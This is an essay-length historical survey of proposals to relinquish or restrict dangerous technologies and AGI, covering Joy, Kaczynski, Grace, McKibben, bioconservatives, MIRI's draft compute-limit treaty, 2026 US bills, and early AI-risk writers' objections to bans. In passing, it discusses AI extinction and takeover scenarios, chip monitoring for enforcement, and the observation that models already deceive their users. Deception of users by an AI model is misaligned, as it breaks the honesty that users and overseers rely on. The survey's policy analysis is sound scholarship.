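Joy argued that compliance becomes harder to verify as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. He thought verification had been simpler for nuclear technology in 1945 because military and commercial uses were reasonably separable, governments could do the military research in national laboratories, and other countries could detect tests and measure radioactivity. The military and commercial uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics cannot be separated in this way, and companies were developing these technologies for profit. Inspectors would therefore have to examine commercial work, both online and in physical facilities, and Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. He suggested new protections for intellectual property to make the openness bearable. He also wanted scientists and engineers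 to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary, even if doing so seriously harmed them personally.

Joy thus conceded much of Kaczynski's argument. He agreed that the dangerous and useful parts of technology are hard to separate in practice, and concluded that the world would need much more inspection. But the biological weapons regime he took as his model was a poor choice, because the 1972 convention has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

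### Radioactive toothpaste

Twenty-two years later, the AI researcher Katja Grace responded to people she knew in her field who found it painful to seem to side with Luddites. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that they were confused, because some technologies are better than others and a good pro-technology vision should include the good ones and leave out the bad. If AGI is likely to destroy the world, she reasoned, it is about as bad as a technology can be, and keeping it out of a technological utopia is no more Luddite than keeping out radioactive toothpaste.

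As a reply to the insult this works, since a person who loves technology can still dislike a particular machine.

The analogy is less helpful on whether a ban can stay narrow. Toothpaste is a finished product, and a country can refuse one kind without affecting the factories that make the others. AGI would be a further stage of research that is already under way, using chips and methods that also have other uses. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's version of this objection. He wrote that graphics processors (the chips used to train AI) are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. In his view, restraint by all the leading companies would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress were both "brought to complete severe halts across the whole Earth". Halting all progress in computing would be much closer to what the neo-Luddites wanted.

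Grace answers that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. In one discouraging example, she says that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list is enough to answer people who call restraint unheard of, but it doesn't show that restraint is usually wise or precise.

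She also argues that obstruction does not require much understanding, because clumsy regulation slows things down too. This supports her case that a slowdown is feasible, but it is in tension with the toothpaste example. A clumsy rule slows AGI by slowing the technologies near it, and the people who wanted those technologies will have a fair complaint.

### Biological weapons

Countries that joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention agreed to give up their weapons and stockpiles and to stop developing more. They kept microbiology, vaccines and antibiotics, and they may still study dangerous pathogens to defend against them. The convention allows this because it defines what it bans largely by purpose, so the same culture of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant.

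Medicine did not suffer much, although on Kaczynski's account it should have, since weapons and vaccines come from the same science. But the signatories could not be sure that the others were complying, because a weapons programme can look like a vaccine programme from outside. The Soviet violation supports Joy's rule about verification and, to some extent, Kaczynski's view that bans get broken. It does not support his claim that giving up the bad parts of technology means giving up the good parts too.

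In one respect, the comparison with germ weapons makes restricting AGI look easier than it is, because governments did not badly want the weapons they gave up. Germ weapons are slow and may infect the side that releases them, so armies had little use for them.

### Human reproductive cloning

Cloning is a closer test of Kaczynski's views, since he singled out human genetic engineering as something no society would hold back for long. Grace cites the cloning and genetic manipulation of humans as technologies that countries barely pursue, even without an explicit agreement. She mentions the scientist in China who went to prison for editing babies' genes.

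The technique used to create Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, puts the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. The resulting embryo could become a cloned animal, or researchers could take stem cells from it. A country that wants to prevent cloned babies can therefore ban making the embryo or only ban implanting it. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to place such an embryo in a woman's womb but continued to license research on cloned embryos. Germany's law forbids making the embryo at all. Britain gave up only cloned children, while Germany also gave up a line of stem-cell research. Both kept fertility treatment and the rest of genetics.

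Cloning could be banned this narrowly because a late, recognisable step separates the useful research from what people object to. But demand for cloned children is small, and thirty years of restraint is not long by Kaczynski's standards. The same kind of restraint would be much harder to maintain for AGI, since whoever built it could expect enormous profits if it did not act against them.

### Very large training runs

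For AI, the nearest thing to a recognisable step is the training run, the long computation that produces a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. The treaty would prohibit new runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

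The numbers are reasonably consistent. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at typical training precision. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about four years to reach the prohibited level, but only about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval.

Under this treaty, people would keep electricity, medicine, ordinary computers and the AI models they already have, but they would give up better models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much training as the treaty would allow. People could go on using it, but nobody could train another like it in the same way. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so the ban would also cover some harmless ones. They acknowledge that the agreement forgoes beneficial AI, costs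 industry and investors money, and creates some risk of authoritarian abuse.

Yudkowsky's objection about algorithms still applies. As methods improve, a training run of a given size produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit on run size becomes weaker every year. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Entanglement causes the most trouble here, because a better training method may be as useful for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. If governments had to keep lowering the limit and widening the list of forbidden research, the ban would spread into ordinary computing. The drafters hope to avoid this by making the halt conditional. It might last for decades, but it would not need the permanence that Kaczynski thought impossible.

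The hardware that frontier AI needs makes it easier to restrict than Joy expected. He feared technologies that would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. Frontier AI requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which also makes its development harder to move underground than Kurzweil's argument suggests. The coalition would find and monitor the chips using intelligence agencies, records of power consumption and eventually tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. Kaczynski warned revolutionaries against pursuing any other goal, such as social justice, because they would have to keep modern communications and transport to enforce it. Enforcing an AGI ban would likewise require a working industrial society, so its enforcers could hardly share his programme.

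In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban AI systems based on their abilities. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would apply to any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This definition covers AGI as well as superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs".

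The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", among them the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Like Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, this ban names specific capabilities. But Scher and colleagues note that models already lie to their users, so a literal reading of the deception clause might ban products that people use every day. A rule about capabilities can therefore be broader than a rule about the size of training runs, even though it sounds more precise.

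That March, Sanders had proposed a blunter measure in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The halt would apply equally to a company that wants to train a more powerful model and one that wants to run an existing model for hospitals. By itself, it would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model in an existing data centre.

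## Bill McKibben and the bioconservatives on limiting technology

In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben called for a stop to developing genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the same three technologies that had frightened Joy. McKibben was best known for *The End of Nature* (1989), an early popular book about climate change. Sale had already counted him among the neo-Luddites, and Bostrom soon listed him as a bioconservative. Anyone who wanted to group the case against AGI with hostility to technology could therefore point to McKibben, who was nonviolent and had written about intelligent machines. But most AI risk researchers did not share his main reason for stopping such machines.

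### What McKibben thought people would lose

McKibben objected most to germline engineering, which alters an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit. He granted that it might one day prevent congenital disease and lengthen lives, but still considered such techniques "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of", a line quoted in Reason's *Enough Already*, a hostile review by the science writer Ronald Bailey. Parents might choose genes to improve a child's mood or memory, and the child would have no say. A child who later ran a fast race could not be sure how much of the achievement was his own. McKibben also expected parents to enhance their children largely because other parents were doing so, with each year's improvements making the previous year's children obsolete.

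McKibben had similar worries about machines. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of *Enough*, the engineers he had interviewed looked forward to atom-sized servants that could make anything. *More Than Enough*, his article on nanotechnology from the same period, compared this prospect to King Midas's gift and expressed fear of a world "where it's impossible to live the lives we need to live". Some of the same people also wanted physical immortality, which filled him with "blackest foreboding". He thought that without death no moment would matter more than any other.

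All these objections depend on the idea that people find meaning by struggling against limits. McKibben drew on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who used the term "flow" for the absorption people feel when a task stretches their skill. McKibben suggested that someone who already knew his own design specifications would have less to find out by trying.

This is fairly close to Kaczynski's power process, since both men thought people need goals that take effort. But Kaczynski dismissed sport and hobbies as surrogate activities, whereas McKibben's favourite example of a meaningful struggle was running a marathon. Kaczynski concluded that industrial society had already ruined human life. McKibben said that meaning had been in decline "almost since the start of civilization", which sounds like a premise borrowed from the radicals. But he thought plenty was left and wanted to keep it.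 His conclusion depends only on the claim that the new technologies would remove limits altogether.

Bailey's best reply was that nobody chooses their own genes. Some children inherit early heart disease by chance, and he doubted that anyone would resent their parents for preventing it. He added that climbing Half Dome is still hard with ropes and pitons, and that an enhanced climber would move on to harder cliffs. The climbing argument seems right for enhancements that raise ability by degrees, but it is less persuasive for machines that outdo people at everything.

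McKibben was already warning of catastrophe in 2003. A reviewer for The Texas Observer quoted his claim that recent technologies "put us all in clear danger of extinction", and defended him in advance against conservatives who would call him a Luddite. Joy and the journalist Michael Pollan emphasized different arguments in their blurbs for the book, which are reproduced on the page *Bill McKibben*. Joy warned that the three technologies "clearly threaten our civilization and even our species" and did not mention meaning, while Pollan wrote about human identity and did not mention extinction.

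Bailey called McKibben a technophobe and tried hard to link him to disreputable people and ideas, including despots and the ideologies that killed tens of millions in the twentieth century. But he never mentioned Kaczynski, although Bauerlein had connected the two men in print seven years earlier. This suggests that by 2003 the Unabomber was not the first comparison a hostile reviewer would think of.

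### Ming China, Tokugawa Japan and the Amish

McKibben offered three cases as proof that societies can refuse a technology. The Chinese admiral Zheng He led fleets of some 300 huge ships as far as Arabia and Somalia between 1405 and 1430. The emperors then burned the fleet and made it a capital crime to build a boat with more than two masts. Tokugawa Japan, in McKibben's telling, outlawed firearms for two centuries because the samurai thought them crude. The Amish decide together which new devices to admit into their communities.

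Reason's reviewer answered the first two examples well, pointing out that absolute rulers made those decisions to protect their own power and that the Japanese peasants who went without guns had not relinquished anything. Historians have also doubted that Japan gave up guns so thoroughly. These cases are also hard to use in support of a ban on AGI because Western navies forced both countries to open their ports in the nineteenth century. A country can refuse a technology alone, but it may suffer for it later if its rivals do not refuse it too.

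Bailey thought the Amish proved the opposite of what McKibben wanted, because they abstain without stopping anyone else. He concluded that technophobes should likewise decline whatever they dislike and leave other people alone. This argument has some force against an objection about the meaning of one's own life, but none against the claim that AGI might kill everyone, because people who declined to use AGI would die too.

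### Fukuyama, Kass and the ETC Group

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known bioconservative case in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He argued that human rights rest on a shared human nature, and that drugs and genetic engineering could alter that nature until there was no common basis for treating people as equals. He wanted to ban reproductive cloning completely and give regulators the power to allow treatment and forbid enhancement, but he did not want to stop biotechnology as a whole.

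Fukuyama, a leading bioconservative, discussed AI briefly. He suspected that machines would come close to human intelligence but doubted that they would ever have human emotions, and he was mainly interested in whether a conscious machine would undermine the idea of human dignity. He also mentioned Joy's fear of self-replicating machines, the kind of argument AI risk researchers rely on, but set it aside. He thought such threats were the easiest to deal with because they were obvious, and people likely to be killed by their own machine would take precautions.

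Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher, chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush set up in 2001 and which included Fukuyama. In 2002 a majority of the council recommended a ban on cloning to produce children and a four-year moratorium on cloning for research. Its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy* covered the use of biotechnology to get better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happier minds, but did not cover AI. The council discussed the usual worries about safety, fairness and freedom, then asked what would still be troubling if these were settled. One of its answers was that a drug can separate an achievement from the effort that normally earns it, which is very close to McKibben's point about the marathon.

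In *The Big Down*, published in January 2003, the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns against corporate control of new technologies, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials while governments evaluated them. Its most practical reason was that companies were already selling products containing tiny particles whose health effects hardly anyone had studied. The report discussed computing mainly as one of the fields that nanotechnology might combine with, and the proposed moratorium did not cover AI.

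McKibben and the bioconservatives were not fringe figures in the way Kaczynski was, and one of them, Kass, advised a president. They also came from different sides of politics. In *Enough Is Not Enough*, the Southern Baptist theologian Russell Moore (2007) wrote that he could hardly imagine having less in common with anyone than with McKibben, yet he found himself saying "Amen" to much of McKibben's book. A secular technologist of the time might still have disliked being grouped with Kass, whose council had tried to delay research on cloned embryos, but that would have been a dislike of religious conservatism and had little to do with Kaczynski's bombings.

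### Objecting to success and objecting to failure

In Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology* (2019), McKibben distinguished his objection from the safety argument. He left open whether the AI disasters people had imagined would ever happen, but argued that "even if AI works as it's supposed to", it would replace human beings as the measure of meaning in the world. Similarly, he thought the health risks of germline engineering were good reasons to avoid it, but that the deepest reason had to do with what it means to be human.

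AI risk researchers object to AGI because it may not work as intended, so technical progress could in principle answer their objection. A convincing demonstration that an AGI would do what people want, and keep doing it, would remove most of their case for a ban. It would not satisfy McKibben, who might be more troubled by a machine that worked perfectly than by one that kept breaking down. The researchers' worry about extinction also concerns very powerful systems, whereas McKibben's objection applies even to a weak program that takes over work someone used to enjoy.

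The following table sorts the main figures by their reason for objecting and by how much technology they wanted to stop.

| Reason | One technology, or a few | Most modern technology |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human meaning | McKibben, Fukuyama, Kass | Kaczynski |
| Catastrophe | Joy, the later AI risk researchers | Kaczynski, as a further reason |

Kaczynski belongs in both rows of the table because he cared most about freedom and the power process but also expected the system to destroy or subjugate humanity. Of the others in the table, the later risk researchers differ from him most, in both scope and main reason, while McKibben differs only in scope.

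The rows overlap. Joy feared accidents and malice above all, but he also worried that people who merged with robots would lose their humanity. Suppose a well-behaved AGI ran the world kindly, but humans no longer had any influence over anything. Some risk researchers would call this a failure of safety because people had lost control. Others would accept it if people were content, and Kaczynski would have said that those people had become domestic animals. Whether that outcome counts as a catastrophe depends on what one values, so risk researchers cannot entirely avoid the bioconservatives' question.

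### The transhumanist replies

Bostrom replied to the bioconservatives in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. He distinguished the fear that becoming posthuman might be degrading in itself from the fear that posthumans might threaten ordinary people.

Bostrom answered the first objection by distinguishing two meanings of "dignity". It can mean moral status, the basic respect every person is equally owed, or a quality such as nobility or composure, which some people have more of than others. He saw no reason why a posthuman should lack either. He observed that a hunter-gatherer might already consider modern people posthuman, yet they have not lost their moral status by using medicine and machines. Kass had urged people to respect what nature gives them. Bostrom replied that nature also gives them cancer, malaria and dementia, so they must decide for themselves which of its gifts to keep.

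The second fear came from some lawyers and bioethicists who predicted that enhanced people would regard ordinary ones as fit for slavery or slaughter, and who wanted to make inheritable genetic modification an international crime. Bostrom replied that societies already contain people of very different abilities, and that laws and institutions restrain the strong from murdering the weak. This is reasonable for enhanced people, who would be somebody's children, brought up among other people and dependent on them. It would be a poor reason to trust an AGI, and Bostrom later argued in *Superintelligence* that ordinary institutions might not restrain one.

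In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), James Hughes, a sociologist who was then running the World Transhumanist Association, gave opponents of human enhancement the harsher label "BioLuddites", including both religious conservatives such as Kass and environmentalists such as McKibben. His main argument was that rights belong to persons, meaning beings with self-awareness and desires, rather than to humans as such. An enhanced human, or even an ape or a machine, might therefore qualify as a citizen. Unlike libertarians, he wanted governments to test new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone.

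If Hughes is right about persons, Fukuyama loses his main premise, but a being that counts as a person can still be dangerous. Hughes and Bostrom were reasonably answering the argument from dignity, which their opponents had mostly made. They dealt with catastrophic risk elsewhere, Hughes in a 2001 paper on relinquishment and Bostrom in his work on human extinction. But the label "BioLuddite" describes a person by what he wants to stop and leaves out his reason, so it fits someone who fears a deadly accident as easily as someone who fears a loss of meaning. A reader who had seen Hughes and Bostrom refute the BioLuddites could therefore easily suppose that they had also refuted the argument from safety.

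### The values objection in its own right

The bioconservatives may also have been right. Plenty of people would refuse a safe technology because of what it would do to an activity they value. Sports authorities ban some drugs partly because they are harmful, but few runners would want even a harmless drug that let anyone win. People can feel the same about work or thought without being superstitious or disliking machines in general.

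In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) gave what he called the most trivial example he could think of. Chatbots had begun to produce imitation *New Yorker* cartoons on request, complete with the signatures of real cartoonists. He agreed that this was plagiarism and threatened the artists' income, but he minded more that something other than a person was now doing one of the delightful things that people do. He also quoted a joint letter in which prominent mathematicians protested against the way AI was solving the problems on which their profession depends. They wrote that years of training in mathematics had developed understanding and new questions as well as results, and that AI could now deliver the results without the rest.

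Bailey's advice to abstain is weak here because private abstention does not preserve the old way of life when a technology changes what everyone else expects. This is why McKibben wanted a political decision. A cartoonist can refuse to use AI and still lose her living to it, and a student who works through a problem slowly may find that nobody will pay for slow work.

The objection is weak, though, on the question of where to stop. Anaesthetics and washing machines removed a good deal of struggle, and hardly anyone wants it back. McKibben answered that the new technologies lead past a point of no return, but people have said this before about technologies that they later came to like. In *Not Enough (Yet)*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones was surprised by how much of *Enough* he agreed with. He had no wish to trade his humanity for "some ill-defined post-human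 nirvana", but he disagreed with McKibben's claim that the world could do without better science and technology. One can agree with McKibben about what makes a life worth living and still think he underestimated how much more technology people need.

A government would also find a ban on these grounds harder to justify. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, but people disagree about whether effort gives life its meaning, and some would gladly give up effort for leisure. Risk researchers would therefore have had a sound tactical reason to leave the values objection out of an argument for restriction, even if they privately agreed with it and were not afraid of being called Luddites.

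### McKibben's writing on AI since 2019

McKibben returned to AI in *Falter* (2019), where he treated it and germline engineering as threats to human nature comparable to climate change's threat to the rest of nature. His remedy was a mass movement. In the book's opening pages, published by Macmillan as *An Opening Note on Hope*, he recalls that 350.org, the climate group he helped found, had organised demonstrations in every country except North Korea. In an interview published by Common Dreams (2019), he contrasted the climate struggle with the war against fascism and remarked that nobody was asking anyone to kill for the climate.

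Extinction became much more prominent in McKibben's argument in March 2023, when he backed an open letter in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*. The letter called on laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. McKibben wanted to slow the work "by whatever peaceful means we can". He wrote that ten per cent of the people building these systems thought they might extinguish humanity. He seems to have misreported a survey in which the median researcher put the chance of such an outcome at ten per cent.

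Supporters of AI often cited its success in working out the structures of proteins, which should speed up the search for drugs. McKibben accepted that some people might die if scientists took a generation or two longer to do this work without AI. But the sun will last for billions of years, so he thought it "mathematically sound" to accept the delay and avoid the risk of extinction. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a very long delay in technological progress. The two reasoned alike even though Bostrom, a transhumanist, wanted to protect a vast posthuman future and McKibben thought that humans were already "good enough".

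McKibben did not move steadily towards the risk researchers after that. Early in 2026, his *My native intelligence considers AI data centers* supported a moratorium on new data centres, mainly because of their gas turbines, water use and effect on society. He called it "a very open question" how useful AI would be, and cited the researcher Gary Marcus's view that language models might be near the limit of their abilities. If Marcus were right, there would be little reason to fear extinction from such models, but McKibben would still want the moratorium.

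By September, McKibben was citing people inside the industry about the danger of AI. In *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, McKibben (2026) described the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic and feared that things were getting out of control. He quoted a senior scientist at Anthropic who put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than ten per cent. He also credited Sanders with calling for a moratorium many months earlier.

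In October McKibben listed pollution, lost jobs and the possible deaths of billions as "pretty good reasons to pull the plug" before turning to meaning. He likened this to his work on climate change, where the main reason to act is the havoc it causes, and the loss of wild nature is "a sadness beneath the fear". This more or less reversed the order of his reasons in 2019, when he left the disaster scenarios open and called the loss of meaning the inevitable result.

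McKibben came to the risk researchers and now cites their estimates, and they did not have to adopt any of his views. He still calls it "a tragic mistake" to remove the limits that define human beings, while many transhumanists hope a safe AGI will eventually remove them. If researchers solved the alignment problem, MIRI would have no further reason for the halt it proposes. McKibben would lose his most urgent reason but would still have his original one, which was to preserve those limits.

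## The reasons AI risk writers gave against restriction, 2000 to 2015

Most people who wrote about catastrophic risks from AGI in the fifteen years after Joy's essay opposed stopping its development, and they published their reasons. The better those reasons explain their position, the less the deterrence claim is needed to explain it.

The earliest reactions come from the Extropians mailing list, where John Clark complained that Bill Joy, in an article in *Wired*, had expressed sympathy for Kaczynski's ideas, if not his methods. Clark called the article "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was sad to find such an attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. On 14 March 2000 another member replied in a thread called *Luddites are everywhere!*. This member ignored the comparison with Kaczynski and objected that Joy had written little about what technology could do for people, and nothing about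 the dangers of universal monitoring or the poor people who would die if economic growth stopped. The member also called Joy's ideas "impossible to implement" and suggested that he give away his fortune and try subsistence farming in Zaire. Several of these objections reappear in the more formal texts.

### Someone else will build it

Max More answered Joy in May 2000 in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He thought relinquishment was unethical, and also unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them enormous benefits and military power. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though such weapons are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He called the proposal a fantasy worthy of "the most blinkered hippies of the '60s".

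In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom made the same case more carefully. He thought it probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. He added that an imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a few violations do little damage, but not for tiny machines that replicate in the wild, since one breach could kill everyone. An AGI capable of destroying humanity would be more like the machines.

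Yudkowsky had apparently made up his mind by 2001, when the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI* put a minus sign beside both "Regulation" and "Relinquishment". Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them. In a chapter on AI as a factor in global risk, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

- *Local* strategies need only one group with enough talent and money.
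- *Majoritarian* strategies need most of a large group, such as a legislature or the countries of the world.
- *Unanimous* strategies fail if a single person or small group defects.

Yudkowsky argued that a small group can usually speed up a desirable technology by itself. Slowing down a dangerous one is difficult because it requires the cooperation of a majority, and giving it up altogether requires unanimity, which he considered impossible. This is a good explanation of why a small institute with little money would choose to work on Friendly AI.

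People who did not share the transhumanists' hopes also doubted that relinquishment could work. Molloy (2001) circulated an interview, *Fukuyama on Bill Joy's relinquishment*, in which Francis Fukuyama said that renouncing science was "extremely difficult", beginning with the scientists themselves. Fukuyama was a bioconservative and did not need a respectable excuse for opposing restriction, so his doubts about feasibility were presumably sincere.

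The futility argument is weaker against a delay than against a permanent ban. A ban that failed after twenty years would still have given researchers twenty more years to work on safety. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out a different weakness. Scientists facing a funding cut often call it futile because researchers elsewhere will do the same work, but they almost never call an increase futile, although the same reasoning should apply. This suggests that people use the argument selectively, not that it is false. Bostrom still assumed that people would eventually obtain every important technological capability unless scientific effort more or less ceased, so he focused on the order in which they would obtain them and how quickly.

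### Restraint disarms the careful

Max More thought that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because responsible developers would stop and the most advanced technology would end up with people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He hoped Bill Joy would never become the Neville Chamberlain of twenty-first-century technologies. He wanted open societies to accelerate their research so that they could defend themselves against attacks and accidents, including accidents with AI.

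In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, James Hughes (2007) cited the Soviet Union's secret violation of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. He argued that the United States could respond to an attack because its biomedical research had continued. A complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would have prevented research on vaccines against them. He expected bans on nanotechnology or robotics to block defensive research in the same way.

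This argument is persuasive for pathogens, because a country that studies one carefully may get a vaccine. A careful AGI developer gets a comparable defence only if it knows how to control what it builds. If nobody knows how, a careful developer who finishes first causes the disaster sooner. The argument therefore depends on considerable optimism about alignment, which the Singularity Institute had in its early years and MIRI later lost.

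Fear of rivals led More to recommend going faster, but it can also support regulation. Kaj Sotala of MIRI and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the field's proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), which first appeared as a MIRI report in 2013. They reported a warning from the economist James Miller that every developer might take more risks, assuming that somebody else would take them otherwise. Miller thought a country losing the race might even launch a nuclear first strike. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered an arms race one of the worst possible scenarios, and for that reason they were "generally supportive of regulation".

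### Delay costs lives and other benefits

More objected on ethical grounds that people are already dying. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction" of humanity and thought Joy was complicit in it for wanting to hold back technologies that might stop it. He also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which belief in God requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. More thought Joy had skewed the argument by assuming that relinquishment would work and would require hardly any sacrifice.

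Risk researchers and the people who disagreed with them about risk shared a concern about death. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, began a dialogue with the AGI developer Ben Goertzel by listing what they agreed on. The list in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with the belief that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology can prevent it. Anyone who believes this has a reason not to postpone that technology, even if nobody would call them a Luddite for doing so.

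In a footnote, Bostrom put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day. He suggested that they might count as part of a continuing existential disaster, but only if a desirable future has to contain many of the people now alive. He did not say whether he accepted that condition.

His figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 55 million a year, a little under one per cent of the 6.3 billion people alive in 2002. On the very generous assumption that AGI would end all death on the day it arrived, 55 million people would die because of a year's delay. The delay would still save more people alive today than that if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept a far longer delay, as Bostrom argued in 2003. The deaths are therefore a strong reason against delay only for people who think that waiting would hardly make AGI safer.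 Most of these writers did think so, at least about a ban, because they expected less careful developers to carry on.

Max More went further, writing that mere survival was "ethically and spiritually inadequate" and that relinquishment might still be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's odds. He cited Nietzsche in support. Few of the later risk researchers would have agreed with him, but his objection applied even to a ban that worked, so fear of resembling Kaczynski is hardly needed to explain his opposition.

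### AGI might reduce other risks

Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He reasoned about the order in which dangerous technologies would arrive:

1. People will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever they do.
2. Destructive nanotechnology will probably be easier to build than a defence against it, so there will be a period of vulnerability.
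3. A superintelligence could shorten that period by designing the defence quickly, and could also advise on policy.
4. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.
5. It is therefore better to get superintelligence early.

Yudkowsky had held a similar view since 2000, when he feared a short war fought with nanotechnology. In 2008 he added that nanotechnology would supply enough computing power for people to build AI by brute force, without understanding it. Hughes argued more broadly that technology could protect people from pandemics, asteroids and rapid climate change, so renouncing it might be riskier over the decades than continuing to develop it.

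The weak point in Bostrom's argument is the move from having to face a danger eventually to facing it soon, because people can use the time in between to prepare. In *Superintelligence* he distinguished two kinds of risk. A *state risk* grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation, as with asteroids or a nuclear standoff, so it is better to leave the situation quickly. A *step risk* comes from making a transition, and going slowly may reduce it. The arrival of superintelligence is mainly a step risk, and by 2014 Bostrom gave considerable weight to the time a later arrival would leave for work on control, though he still did not call for a ban. His argument for facing the danger soon also assumed that dangerous nanotechnology was on its way, and nobody has yet built a machine like the ones he feared.

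Bostrom's definition of existential risk gave him a further reason to oppose a permanent ban. He defined it as a risk that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By that definition, a world that stopped for ever at its present level of technology would have suffered an existential disaster even if everyone in it were comfortable. One of his examples was a world government, run by a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement, that suppressed technological progress. He considered such outcomes much less likely than sudden extinction. This example is the nearest he came in the paper to discussing neo-Luddites, and he treated them as a possible danger to humanity rather than an embarrassment.

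### Enforcement would need intrusive surveillance

More believed that relinquishment would in practice lead to authoritarian control and still fail, but he left the argument for another essay. He said that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia", and he thought Joy should have been explicit about the traditional means of suppressing knowledge, such as burning books.

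Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that regulation would have to be global, because one uncooperative country might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that every government would have to enforce it at home. They found large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and doubted that voters would accept it for the sake of AGI alone. The amount of surveillance needed would depend on how easily someone could build AGI in secret. Several writers thought that hiding an AGI project would be much easier than hiding a nuclear weapons programme. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which less elaborate surveillance might detect. The size and cost of the data centres that companies now use to train AI suggest that they were right about the investment.

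Unlike writers who complained about surveillance, Bostrom thought it was worth promoting, provided that the public could also watch the agencies conducting it, because it would make necessary regulation easier to enforce. In his paper, limited surveillance is one of the reasons people can evade bans.

He was also willing to endorse force. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom, and that dangerous replicators were much easier to make than a defence against them. He wanted governments to limit the uses of assemblers temporarily and to monitor compliance. If a country still refused to take part after every effort at persuasion, he thought a coalition would have to compel it, if necessary by striking first. A leading transhumanist was therefore proposing a fairly alarming form of restriction two years after Joy's essay. A writer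 who was very worried about seeming extreme would probably have left it out. However, favouring military action by responsible governments does not make anyone look like a Luddite, so the passage is better evidence of his tolerance for controversy in general than of his attitude to this particular stigma. He did not propose anything comparable for AI, presumably because he expected superintelligence to reduce more risk than it created.

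### Goertzel's doubts about the danger

Goertzel thought restriction was unnecessary because he disputed the danger. The Singularity Institute was then trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) reconstructed the institute's argument in two steps. First, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very fast. Second, it would then probably end up with one of the many kinds of mind that do not fit complex and fragile human values, and would not keep humans around. Goertzel agreed that the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he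 didn't accept them.

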